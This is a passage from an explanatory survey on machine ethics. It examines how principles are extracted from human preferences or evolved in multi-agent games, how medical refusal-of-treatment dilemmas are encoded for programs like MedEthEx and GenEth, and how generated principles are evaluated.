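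| Executor | Accuracy, original method | Agreement with language model | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5 | – | 65.5 | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 73.4 | 64.6 | 78.4 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 75.2 |
| Many small decision trees (LightGBM) | 61.3 | 72.8 | 64.6 | 76.5 |
| One decision tree | 58.0 | 67.3 | 62.3 | 74.8 |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote agreed on only 73.4% of pairs, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement. When they disagreed, exactly one of them matched the human choice. Their accuracies imply that the language model was the one that matched on 15.2% of all pairs and the majority vote on 11.4%. The language model was therefore right in only about 57% of the disagreements, which is a weak reason to treat its interpretation of the constitution as correct.

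Its small advantage may come from preferences the language model learned in training rather than from the constitution. The model can use those preferences to fill gaps, while a majority vote can use only the 30 principles. Some of the original principles were also nearly useless. In one run on AlpacaEval, half of them applied to at most 0.4% of the 520 training pairs, or about two pairs. The principles in that run averaged 88% accuracy on the training pairs and 59% on new ones.

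ICAI+ almost closes the gap between the majority vote and the language model. Many of its principles include exceptions, such as preferring complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". Each exception resolves one kind of conflict within the principle itself, so the executor has less to decide.

Decision trees did worst, and a proof by Clifford and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose an odd number d of principles each vote for A or B, and a tree must report the majority. Any branch that ends in A must check at least (d + 1)/2 votes for A, because otherwise the unchecked votes could still produce a majority for B. That leaves at most (d − 1)/2 votes unchecked, so the branch covers at most 2^((d − 1)/2) of the 2^(d − 1) vote patterns in which A wins. The tree therefore needs at least 2^((d − 1)/2) branches, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A priority vote needs only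 2d + 1 branches, or 59. A tree small enough to read will tend to follow a few strong principles and ignore many weak ones. But a majority vote can be described in one sentence, so designers don't have to give up accuracy to get a readable executor.

### The same words in different models

Models also interpret the same principle differently. Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles to different models and looked at pairs of answers where two models both considered a principle relevant. The two models favoured the same answer 72% of the time for the original principles and 73% for the refined ones. When one model applied the same principles twice, it favoured the same answer both times in 81% of cases, so about two-thirds of the disagreement between models may be noise that also appears when a single model repeats the task.

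The rest depends a good deal on which models are compared. For the original principles, DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another 78% to 80% of the time, while pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, agreed 65% to 67% of the time. Stronger models may therefore interpret principles more similarly, although the 81% is an average, and stronger models may also agree with themselves more often than that.

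Different models can also find different explanations for the same choices. DeepSeek v3.1 produced principles from PRISM about understanding the user's concern and the context of personal relationships, while GPT-4o-mini produced principles about inviting further discussion, giving advice on cash flow and not mentioning earlier recipe failures. The two constitutions reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices. Principles about relationships and recipes are hard to compare, whereas anyone could compare MedEthEx's rule with its rivals by looking at their bounds on the three duties.

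Other researchers have tried to improve the executor. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models to draft an answer, criticise it against whatever principles they are given, and revise it if necessary. On principles that had not appeared in training, a language-model judge preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with models that were only given the principles in their instructions. But the training also rewarded revisions that a language-model judge preferred, so the models learned to apply principles as that judge interprets them. Training executors with the same judge could make them more consistent without making their interpretations correct.

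### MAC: adding, editing and removing rules

Unlike Inverse Constitutional AI, MAC (Multi-Agent Constitution Learning; Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly revises its constitution in response to the executor's mistakes. It learns to tag personal information in documents, using examples that people have tagged.

The program uses four language-model agents. The annotator tags eight documents using the current rules, if there are any; there are none at first. The decision agent examines the private phrases the annotator missed and the harmless ones it tagged, then decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule. A third agent writes new rules and a fourth edits old ones. The annotator then tags the same documents again, and the program accepts the change only if the score improves. A rule that helps with these eight documents can make tagging worse on others, so the program also periodically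 checks the constitution on separate documents and keeps the best version.

MAC has two levels, one where three agents generate principles and one where the annotator selects behaviour. Because the annotator tests each change, MAC fits the rules to the model that will use them.

The score is F1, which combines the share of tagged phrases that were private with the share of private phrases that the annotator tagged. The table shows results out of 100 for the largest model tested, which had 14 billion parameters.

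| Documents | MAC | Better of two other prompt-writing methods | Best ready-made tagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 67.3 | 50.1 | 57.3 |
| Finance | 45.5 | 28.8 | 44.7 |
| Healthcare | 26.7 | 20.6 | 12.0 |

These scores come from only 16 test documents in each field and seem unstable. In another of the paper's experiments, learned constitutions with no added examples scored about 16 in healthcare and 73 on legal documents. With a model of 3 billion parameters, MAC also scored lower than one of the other methods in healthcare, 9.7 compared with 16.5.

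The rules are easy to read. Under one rule for legal documents, the annotator marks specific dates of personal events, such as "22 August 2003", but not vague ones such as "on a day in June". Under a healthcare rule, the annotator marks subtypes of heart failure in a patient's history as private, but not generic medical conditions. A generic diagnosis can be just as sensitive, so this rule reflects how people labelled one collection of documents rather than a general view of privacy.

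Thareja and colleagues also adapted MAC to teach a model to call software functions correctly. Accuracy rose from 82% to 87.5% with rules about things like supplying the right type of argument.

### Constitutions evolved for a group

Principles can also be generated without human choices or tagged examples. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, select constitutions by their results. Six language-model agents, in two teams of three, gather materials on a six-by-six grid for 40 turns. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminates the agent that has contributed least. Agents can also message, steal from and attack each other.

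All the agents in a run follow the same constitution. Its score is

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C),

where P is the share of the building projects completed, V is the share of agents still alive at the end, and C is the level of conflict. Since the overseer always removes four of the six agents, V cannot exceed 1/3 and S cannot exceed 0.6.

The search started with a constitution that encouraged sabotage and hoarding. A language model rewrote promising constitutions based on their scores. The search used three separate populations, which exchanged their best constitutions every five rounds. Kumar and colleagues compared the winning constitution with the starting one, a generic one (be helpful, harmless and honest), and one that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in a single attempt.

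| Constitution | Score | Projects completed | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoarding | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Generic | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| One attempt by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules in order of priority. Under the first, "Deposit First", an agent carrying a material that its team needs must deposit it at once. Under the generic constitution, an agent in the same position wasted a turn announcing where it had found wood, because it thought honesty required sharing information. The specific rule leaves the agent less to interpret, and the priority order settles most conflicts between rules in advance.

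The comparison with Claude is less fair than it looks. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the goal of the search, but the prompt they print describes the game without the formula for S, while the evolving constitutions received their scores after every trial. The completion figures also don't fit the printed rules. With eliminations, the agents have 180 turns in total and can gather one unit per turn, but the two projects need 300 units. Completing 91% would be impossible, so the simulation must have differed from its description. The ranking can still be right if all four constitutions ran in the same simulation.

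This is close to a working version of Hare's test for moral rules, since the program evaluates each complete set of rules by what happens when everyone follows it. But Hare's test counts everyone's interests, whereas a finished building would count the same in S no matter who benefited from it.

The simulation's code labels each rule a "MoralRule", but "Deposit First" is a work instruction. Even for the rule against attacking and stealing, the stated reason is that "minimizing conflict protects score". MAC's rules about dates and function calls are also principles only in the sense that they settle new cases, without stating anything about right and wrong.

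### Moral principles or annotators' tastes?

The constitutions extracted from people's choices initially look like descriptions of taste. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven datasets for recurring differences between preferred and rejected answers. In Chatbot Arena, answers with headings, lists and bold type won 19 percentage points more often than others of the same length. Reddit users liked slang and jokes, which people in two other datasets disliked.

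The datasets also disagree about more serious matters. In Chatbot Arena, refusals won 31 points less often, and users often preferred toxic answers to refusals. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 points less often. Constitutions extracted from the two datasets could therefore contradict each other. These figures are correlations, so they do not prove that people chose answers for these reasons.

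A choice alone can also suggest the wrong reason. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers ask for clarification, and the preferred one is longer. The annotator rejected the shorter answer because it seemed snarky and told the user to write in English, but a program given only the choice might conclude that people want more detail.

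Bell and colleagues therefore drew half of a ten-principle constitution from people's written reasons for their choices, and the other half from survey answers about the values AI should follow. For comparison, they ran the original method on the choices alone. It produced ten principles about clarity, detail, politeness and helpfulness, with nothing about harm or fairness. The new constitution included principles about acting impartially and avoiding false or harmful information. Of 51 people who compared the two lists, 43 found the new one more morally grounded and 2 found the old one more so.

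Most of the improvement may come from the survey answers. Words about fairness appeared in 11.5% of them but in only 0.7% of the written reasons, and words about safety appeared in 10.7% of the answers and 2.5% of the reasons. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and found almost no difference in moral grounding (3.90 out of 5 for the new principles and 3.96 for the old). People may approve of nearly any sensible principle until they see what the rest of the list leaves out. But the choice of constitution did affect behaviour. Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 requests designed to provoke harmful answers. The model trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, and the other model did so in 37%.

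Some of the extracted principles can also arguably be called moral. When Henneking and Beger rewrote answers to fit five of Anthropic's principles, the extracted constitutions reproduced over 90% of the choices. The method can apparently recover moral principles when the answers differ mainly in how well they fit them. It matters little that annotators may never have thought of the principles, since Rawls's competent judges did not consciously apply any either.

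Rawls's requirement that the judgements concern real conflicts is harder to meet. Someone who picks the tidier of two holiday plans is not judging a conflict of interests, and no method can extract a moral principle from that choice. A constitution extracted from ordinary training data therefore mostly describes taste, with some moral views mixed in. GenEth avoided this problem because an ethicist chose its dilemmas.

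Such a description is still useful to someone who disagrees with the preferences it describes. Movva and colleagues used theirs to find choices in Chatbot Arena that favoured harmful answers over refusals, and relabelled them. A model trained on the corrected data scored 37% higher on a safety test, with no loss of general performance. The researchers had to judge for themselves that those users had chosen badly, because counting more votes could not have shown it.

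## Turning a dilemma into something a program can process

Before any of these systems can learn from a case, someone has to put it into a form the program can read. How they do this can determine the answer to the dilemma before the learning starts.

I.M. Matters (2008), a magazine for American internists, describes a woman with failing kidneys whose heart failure no longer responds to medicine. Her doctors have explained at length why she needs dialysis. She refuses, saying she wants to live but does not believe she needs it, and her children beg the doctors to force her. Doctors in this position often ask for a psychiatric assessment because they assume they must respect a competent patient's refusal. If the psychiatrist finds her competent, her doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change her mind.

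### One refusal, three encodings

In MedEthEx's format, the case becomes six numbers.

| Duty | Accept | Try again | Differential for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Beneficence | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Autonomy | +2 | −1 | +3 |

These are the same scores as for the religious patient who refused an antibiotic, so the program gives the same answer, which is to accept her refusal. The scores show how much is at stake under each duty but leave out her mistaken belief, her wish to live and her children. Whoever encoded the case has also judged that her refusal is fully autonomous and that hearing the arguments again would be only a mild intrusion.

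As default rules, the kind that GRACE uses, the case needs two reasons and a priority:

- refusal rule: if a competent patient refuses a treatment, accept the refusal;
- welfare rule: if a treatment would prevent serious harm, try to persuade the patient to have it.

The refusal rule has priority, so the answer is again to accept. This encoding preserves the reason for the verdict, which her children could read and dispute. Like GRACE's harm rule, it leaves out how much harm is at stake. Most of the moral judgment went into setting the priority, but some went into choosing the word "refuses". *Bioethics*, a casebook on law and clinical practice, explains that a patient's autonomous refusal of treatment takes priority over her welfare, but her request for treatment does not. GRACE's example had a broader rule, to follow any wish the patient expresses. If that rule ranked above the welfare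 rule, a patient who asked for a harmful drug would get it.

For a method like Inverse Constitutional AI, the case is a pair of written replies. A doctor describes the woman to a chatbot, and an annotator compares two replies. One advises the doctor to respect her decision, keep her comfortable and tell her that she can change her mind. The other advises the doctor to explain dialysis again in simpler words. The annotator prefers the first. This encoding preserves the most detail, including the advice about comfort, which the other two encodings can't represent. But it doesn't record why the annotator preferred that reply, which may have been concern for autonomy or just a liking for the kinder tone. The doctor also chose whether to call the woman "competent" or "in denial", and both descriptions could be accurate.

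### Choosing the features

According to Dennis and Fisher, researchers don't have a good understanding of what makes something a suitable ethical feature. Dennis and Fisher's survey includes ETHAN, a program that reasons about unmanned aircraft. It treats "do not collide with people" and "do not collide with aircraft" as separate features, although both concern safety.

Counting the same feature under two duties can change a program's verdict. In the dialysis case, the woman's likely death counts against accepting her refusal under both non-maleficence and beneficence. Suppose a program adds up the scores and counts autonomy double. Accepting gets −2 − 2 + 4 = 0 and trying again gets 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, so the doctor should try again. If a single welfare duty replaces non-maleficence and beneficence, accepting gets −2 + 4 = 2 and trying again gets 2 − 2 = 0, so the doctor should accept. A program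 that learns its weights can correct for the overlap, but only if its training cases reveal it. MedEthEx avoids this problem because it doesn't add its scores.

Some facts matter without being reasons for or against an action. The woman's false belief is not a reason to treat her, but it may weaken her refusal as a reason not to. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit call GenEth's encoding "flat" because every consideration in it is of the same type. Their own encoding is a graph of reasons, with added amplifiers that strengthen a reason, attenuators that weaken it and undercutters that cancel it. Suppose the refusal has a weight of 4 and the danger to her life a weight of 3. If her false belief halves the weight of the refusal, the danger outweighs it. In MedEthEx, the person encoding the case would have to make that adjustment privately, by lowering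 the autonomy score.

The structure of the graph matters a great deal. Alcaraz and colleagues generated 500 artificial cases, used 200 to estimate the weights and tested the result on the other 300. With 50 considerations, the estimated weights gave the right answer in 90% to 95% of the test cases, depending on the formula for combining them. When every consideration had the same weight, 62% to 73% of the answers were still right. For real cases, someone would have to draw the graph, and they suggest professional ethicists. Since the experiments used random graphs, the percentages may be quite different for real dilemmas.

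### What a 2 means

In MedEthEx and GenEth, a score of 2 for harm does not have to equal a 2 for autonomy, because each clause compares a duty only with that duty's own bound. But the steps within a duty have to be equal, because the program subtracts one score from another. If no harm is 0, an injury is −1 and death is −2, the program treats the step from injury to death as no greater than the step from no harm to injury.

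A program that adds its scores also needs a common unit. Alcaraz and colleagues describe two actions scored on preventing harm and respecting autonomy, with A = (1, −1) and B = (−1, 2). If the two scores count equally, B scores higher, 1 to 0. If a point for autonomy counts half as much as a point for preventing harm, A scores higher, 0.5 to 0. Whoever encodes the cases for such a program must choose this relative weight, unless the program learns it from the verdicts.

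Even in MedEthEx, changing one score by a single point can reverse the verdict on dialysis. The table lists the differentials for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

| Autonomy score for accepting | Differentials for accepting | Differentials for trying again | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | (−4, −4, +3) | (+4, +4, −3) | Accept |
| +1 | (−4, −4, +2) | (+4, +4, −2) | Try again |

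In the first row, accepting satisfies the condition "autonomy at least +3". In the second row, accepting satisfies no condition, but trying again satisfies "non-maleficence at least +1 and autonomy at least −2".

The psychiatrist's finding does not determine which row is right, because every patient in MedEthEx is a competent adult, including the cancer patient in denial, whose refusal scored only +1. The woman who doesn't believe she needs dialysis seems more like him than like the religious patient. To score her refusal, the encoder has to judge how well she understands her condition and whether pain, medication or irrational fear is affecting her choice, then combine these judgments into one number.

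*METHAD* handles these factors separately. Each factor, such as whether the patient has decisional capacity, contributes to an autonomy value between 0 and 1. This allows finer distinctions and shows where the value came from, but someone still has to judge each factor.

### The option nobody listed

The Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, describes a patient, Mr. Young, who refused a CT scan and told ethicists that such procedures sometimes made him uncomfortable. The ethicists concluded that his doctors could not justify treating him over his objection, partly because his history of involuntary hospitalisations would make force traumatic. They recommended building trust and giving him emotional and psychological support, to see if he would change his mind. A program given only the options "force the scan" and "accept the refusal" could not have recommended this.

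The woman's doctor could also ask her, without arguing, what she thinks is causing her symptoms. Suppose this scores 0 on non-maleficence and beneficence, because it leaves the outcome open, and +2 on autonomy, while the other two actions keep their original scores. Compared with accepting, asking has differentials of (+2, +2, 0), which satisfy "non-maleficence at least +1 and autonomy at least −2". Compared with trying again, it has (−2, −2, +3), which satisfy "autonomy at least +3". Neither reverse comparison satisfies any condition, so asking is the best of the three actions by MedEthEx's rule. However, a program given only the original two actions could not select it.

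A machine can generate its own options, though this moves part of the ethical choice into the software that generates them. Dennis and Fisher describe robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that simulate the consequences of their actions. The first version divided its surroundings into a grid and evaluated every possible move. A later version evaluated only a limited set of options proposed by its control system. Dennis and Fisher point out that the control system must already have been using ethical considerations implicitly. The Bristol researchers were working on a version in which the ethical layer could request more options if the first ones were not good enough.

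### Risk and time

Anderson and Anderson leave time and probability to the part of the system that scores the actions. That part could, for example, multiply each score by the probability of the outcome. Suppose the woman's refusal scores only +1 on autonomy, and her chance of dying without dialysis is p. The differentials for trying again are then (4p, 4p, −2). They satisfy the condition "non-maleficence at least +1 and autonomy at least −2" only if 4p is at least 1. The doctor should therefore try again if the risk of death is at least 25% and otherwise accept the refusal. This threshold follows from the way risk is scored and the bounds that the program learned from four verdicts. No ethicist chose it, and none of the verdicts was about how large a risk has to be. If the encoder instead scored any real chance of death as −2, a 5% risk would be enough to justify trying again.

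Anderson and Anderson also suggest attaching a probability to a clause, perhaps based on how large a majority of ethicists agreed with the verdicts behind it. Because this would record doubt about the principle and the 25% is about the patient's future, a single probability could not represent both.

Any of the scores can change over time. Kidney failure can cause confusion, so a refusal that should be scored +2 on Monday might need to be scored +1 by Friday. EthEl recalculated the harm of a missed dose as the hours passed, but a default rule about "a competent patient" doesn't specify how often to check that the patient is still competent.

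### One visit, several acts

The doctor goes back to the woman's bedside and explains what will happen without dialysis. Two observers might score this visit differently, because one sees it as giving her information, which supports her autonomy, and the other sees it as pressuring her, which violates it.

Jahn and colleagues draw on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that the same movements can count as moving a finger, pulling a trigger or committing murder. They distinguish three levels of description:

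- a primitive action is something the machine does directly, such as dialling a phone number or generating the next piece of text;
- a macro action is a sequence of primitive actions together with their effects;
- a macro action type is a category of such sequences, such as "assess the risk of self-harm".

Moral reasons apply mainly to types of action. A therapy assistant has a reason to respect a patient's privacy but no reason, as such, to generate one particular string of words. Its software therefore has to determine which types each possible reply belongs to. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult when outcomes are uncertain. They suggest that the moral adviser might eventually supply interpretations as well as rules, by deciding what a norm or an action type means when parts of the system interpret it differently.

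### From sensors to facts

A logical program needs true-or-false statements, such as "the patient is upset", but a robot's sensors give continuous readings, such as the volume of her voice. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, point out that there are many ways to convert such readings into such statements. If the designer sets the limit at 70 decibels, the program treats the patient as upset at 71 and calm at 69, though she may be speaking loudly because she is hard of hearing. Charisi and colleagues add that a program can implement an abstract term only in a reduced form, usually with one clear interpretation, so choosing a limit narrows the open-textured term "upset".

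Some designers have avoided the problem by assuming that the facts are available. Dennis and Fisher note that the developers of the ethical governor for autonomous weapons assumed accurate identification of targets "despite the fog of war" and supplied the relevant information in their test scenarios. Simulation helps with physical danger, because a robot can predict whether two bodies will collide. Dennis and Fisher see no similar way to simulate a threat to someone's autonomy.

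### Language models as feature extractors

Language models can read an ordinary description of a dilemma and fill in its features. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) tested this with GPT-4 in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, which expands a 2023 workshop paper of the same name. They used 148 scenarios about whether someone may break a rule against jumping a queue, damaging a neighbour's property or cannonballing into a pool.

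In one of the property scenarios, a stranger offers Hank $1,000 to break all the windows in his neighbour's house. Psychologists had already developed a formula for such cases:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β·comp)))

Here p is the probability that a person finds the action acceptable, "offer" is the stranger's payment, and "comp" is the cost of repairing the damage. The constant β sets how much the payment has to exceed the cost, and γ sets how sharply opinion changes around that point. GPT-4 reads the story and supplies the values, and the formula produces the judgement.

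Kwon and colleagues compared this with other combinations. Some used linear regression to estimate from people's judgements how much each feature counts. The error in the table is the average gap between the predicted and actual probability that people found the action acceptable.

| Source of the features | Source of their values | Source of the judgement | Accuracy (%) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
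| None | None | GPT-4 | 84.3 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Regression | 83.3 | 0.10 |
| Psychologists | GPT-4 | Regression | 84.1 | 0.10 |
| Psychologists | GPT-4 | Psychologists' models* | 84.1 | 0.11 |
| Psychologists | People | Psychologists' models* | 88.1 | 0.08 |

*With a regression for the pool scenarios, which had no such model.

Extracting features brought the predictions much closer to how people's opinions were divided, but it did not make the yes-or-no answers more accurate than GPT-4's own. Part of the closer match may come from the regression, which was fitted to human judgements of these scenarios. More usefully, GPT-4 could find the features itself with almost no loss of accuracy, and many of its features matched the psychologists'.

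A second experiment concerned fishermen who could switch to a powerful new hook. One person's switch does little harm, but if everyone who is interested switches, the fish may die out. On its own, GPT-4 was right in 50% of the cases. When it only estimated the consequences and a psychological model made the judgement, all the answers were right. GPT-4's estimates matched the experimenters' calculations exactly, whereas people expected the harm to begin before the number of fishermen reached the danger point. Its estimates therefore predicted people's judgements less well, with an error of 0.13, compared with 0.06 for people's own estimates. This is a defect in a model of human psychology, but accurate estimates would be better for a robot that has to protect the fish.

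Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, applied the idea to 300 short scenarios involving euthanasia, killing to protect, two kinds of lying, stealing and illegal protest. In a survey, 101 people chose whether to blame the person in each scenario, support them or stay neutral. Their program, COMETH, uses a language model to identify each scenario's main action, then groups scenarios that share an action and received similar judgements. A language model lists yes-or-no features that distinguish the groups, and the program learns a weight for each feature. It uses these weights to assign a scenario to a group and predict the majority's response.

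COMETH agreed with the majority in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when the same language models judged the scenarios directly. Random guessing among three answers would score 33%, so this baseline is very weak. Morlat and colleagues report that one of the models, Llama-8B, scored between 41% and 64% depending on the prompt, which suggests that better prompts could close much of the gap.

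Their worked example shows how extraction can introduce a judgement. A farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The extracted features include "armed attacker", but the sentence describing the scenario mentions neither an attack nor a weapon in the stranger's hands. Most people who judged the scenario supported the farmer, and some may have made the same assumption. If a program records that assumption as a fact, the extracted features already contain most of the farmer's defence.

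The wording of the prompt affected the first step too. Morlat and colleagues tried five ways of asking for the main action. When they asked for a single word, one model reduced a doctor performing euthanasia to "administer", which could also describe giving a vitamin. Prompts that asked for the main act grouped the scenarios much more reliably. Kwon and colleagues tested paraphrases of the prompts that asked GPT-4 for a verdict, but reported only one set of results for the prompts that asked for features, so their experiment does not show how stable the features are.

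Looking inside a model does not yet get around its sensitivity to wording. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines patterns of internal activity that seem to represent moral content. These patterns respond to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" almost as strongly as to sentences about moral matters, and they show little activity when a sentence about a moral matter lacks the word "morally". The fault may lie in the tools for finding such patterns rather than in the models, but a designer who used the patterns to detect moral facts would often detect only the word "morally".

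Language models remove much of the labour of encoding, and they can suggest features and options that a designer has missed. Using them does not settle how a 2 for harm compares with a 2 for autonomy, and when a model assigns the scores, that choice is harder to see. There is still a good reason to separate extraction from judgement. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that the language models of the time weighed moral factors quite differently from people, even as their overall agreement with people improved. With separate steps, a model can identify that the woman has misunderstood her illness, while a principle drawn from ethicists' verdicts determines how much this matters.

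A language model's scores depend on how the case is worded. One nurse might write that a woman "understands the risks and declines dialysis", and another that she "remains in denial". The model could score the autonomy of her refusal +2 from the first note and +1 from the second, which is enough to reverse MedEthEx's verdict. Developers could reword each note and refer the case to a person if the score changes. Rewording won't help if neither nurse recorded why the woman thinks she doesn't need dialysis.

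## How generated principles are evaluated

Once a system has produced a principle, someone has to decide whether it is any good. Anderson and colleagues listed four qualities that a theory of right action should have:

- consistency: it never makes the same action both right and wrong in the same circumstances;
- completeness: it tells people how to act in any ethical dilemma they might face;
- practicality: people can follow it;
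- agreement with intuition: it requires and forbids the same actions as expert ethicists would.

They thought that Bentham's utilitarianism fails only the fourth, while Ross's theory, without a decision principle, can fail all four.

### Consistency, completeness and practicality

These requirements are broader than completeness and consistency in rule learning, which concern only the training cases. GenEth keeps adjusting a principle until it is complete and consistent on those cases, so meeting both conditions is no evidence that the principle works on other cases.

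MedEthEx's rule can be tested on every possible case, because its dilemma has only 18. The rule favours accepting the refusal in 11 of them and trying again in the other seven, and it never favours both actions or neither. It is therefore consistent and complete for this dilemma, but it does not apply to any other.

GenEth's driving principle does worse. When staying in lane conflicts with avoiding a collision, it returns true whichever action is tested as preferable to the other. This makes the principle inconsistent if "preferable" means "better", and incomplete if it means "at least as good as".

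How practical a principle is depends on who has to follow it. Anderson and colleagues argued that a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person with the same data, since it would do the arithmetic exactly, treat everyone impartially and consider every possible action. With MedEthEx, the difficult part is scoring the duties. Its designers planned an interface that asks the user a series of questions about each duty and calculates the score from the answers. A nurse could use it without knowing what a duty differential is, but the result would then depend on the ethicists' judgement in both the training verdicts and the questions.

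A bad principle can pass all three tests. For example, "Never take control of the car" is consistent, complete and simple to follow, so only the fourth criterion rules it out.

### The Ethical Turing Test

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, an examiner tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. Anderson and Anderson devised a variant, inspired by a 2000 article by Allen, Varner and Zinser, in which the machine doesn't have to pass for a person. Ethicists and the program answer the same questions, and the program passes if a "significant number" of its answers match theirs, though there is no fixed pass mark.

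The test had 28 multiple-choice questions on four kinds of dilemma: medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists, including the project's own, answered all of them.

| Ethicist | Answers matching GenEth's | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The project's ethicist | 28 of 28 | 100% |
| Outside ethicist A | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| Outside ethicist B | 25 of 28 | 89% |
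| Outside ethicist C | 24 of 28 | 86% |
| Outside ethicist D | 21 of 28 | 75% |
| All five | 123 of 140 | 88% |
| The four outside ethicists | 95 of 112 | 85% |

(The published text assigns two different scores to one ethicist, apparently through a slip in the numbering. The scores here add up to the published total.)

Of the 28 questions, 17 (about 60%) were training cases. GenEth's principles fit their training cases by construction, so these questions test only whether other ethicists share the verdicts that the program learned from. The other 11, spread across the four domains, tested whether the principles generalise. The driving part, for instance, had all six training cases and two new ones: a driver slightly over the speed limit and a hay bale with no vehicle close behind. From the totals alone, agreement between the outside ethicists and the program on the 11 new questions could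 be anywhere from 61% to 100%.

Anderson and Anderson also report that all five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 questions and that a majority did on the other 11, which they take as a sign of consensus. But there were 17 disagreements on those 11 questions, with at most two on any one of them, so six questions must have had two dissenters each. Because the project's own ethicist always agreed with the program, the four outside ethicists were evenly split on those six questions, and the program had a majority only when the project's ethicist was counted.

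The program's answers were never in a minority. If each question had two possible answers, no other set of answers could have matched the outside ethicists more than 95 times. Disagreement among the ethicists therefore limited the score, and a better principle could not have raised it. On the same assumption, two outside ethicists gave the same answer only 77% of the time on average, so they agreed with the program more often than with one another.

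The most contested questions were about refusals of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. Anderson and Anderson reply that a machine is less likely to work alone in such a sensitive area. They also expect that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant ethical features would raise the score. It might, if the ethicists had been imagining different facts, but a question that spells out how the program scored the case also makes people more likely to give the program's answer.

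### Matching answers and checking the reasoning

Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that such tests are not enough to evaluate a system's behaviour. They object to imitation itself because a machine can give acceptable answers through deception or poor reasoning. They prefer verification, in which designers build a transparent system that explicitly represents how it makes decisions from norms, so that others can check it.

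MedEthEx's dilemma shows that matching answers can be weak evidence of a sound principle. A program that accepted every refusal, whatever the circumstances, would agree with the learned rule in 11 of the 18 cases. If a test drew mostly on those 11, the program would look competent, but anyone who could read its one-line rule would see that it ignores the circumstances.

Anderson and Anderson can accept most of this, because matching verdicts was only one of their four criteria and GenEth's principles are already explicit. Verification can prove that a robot always obeys a rule such as "notify the overseer after every refusal", but it can't show that the rule is a good one. For that, somebody still has to compare the rule with judgements about cases, or with some other moral standard.

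### Reflective equilibrium as a calculation

In the Ethical Turing Test, a disagreement with human judgement always counts against the program, whereas in Rawls's reflective equilibrium the judgement may have to be revised instead. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns reflective equilibrium into a model that a computer can run.

The model starts with a fixed pool of sentences about a topic, along with their negations and the logical relations between them. An agent's commitments are the sentences it accepts, which may be verdicts on cases or general claims. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool, and these are its principles. Three measures apply to each combination of commitments and theory:

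- account (A): how closely the theory's implications match the commitments;
- systematicity (S): how much the theory implies, given how many principles it has;
- faithfulness (F): how far the agent has kept its initial commitments.

The overall score is

Z = α_A·A + α_S·S + α_F·F,

where the three weights add up to 1. Each measure has the form 1 − x². For account, x is the number of mismatches divided by the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations. A contradiction counts as a full mismatch, and so does a commitment that the theory doesn't imply, while an implication that the agent has not yet accepted counts as 0.3. For faithfulness, x is the number of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed, divided by the same total. For systematicity, it is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies. Squaring makes the first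 exception cheap and later ones dearer. In a pool of five sentences, one full mismatch lowers account by 0.04 and a second lowers it by a further 0.12.

The agent chooses the theory that gives the highest score with its current commitments. It then chooses the commitments that give the highest score with that theory, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. The score never falls and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, so the process always ends.

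In a small example based on MedEthEx's four training cases, the pool contains the sentence "always accept a competent adult's refusal" and, for each of the four patients, the sentence "accept this refusal". The general sentence implies the other four. The agent starts with the original verdicts, which are to accept the refusals of the religious patient and the patient who heard false rumours, and to try again with the cancer patient and the patient who may be depressed. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, as in Beisbart and colleagues' own examples.

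| Theory | Verdicts | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four verdicts, as four principles | All kept | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| "Always accept" | All kept | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| "Always accept" | Both "try again" verdicts reversed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

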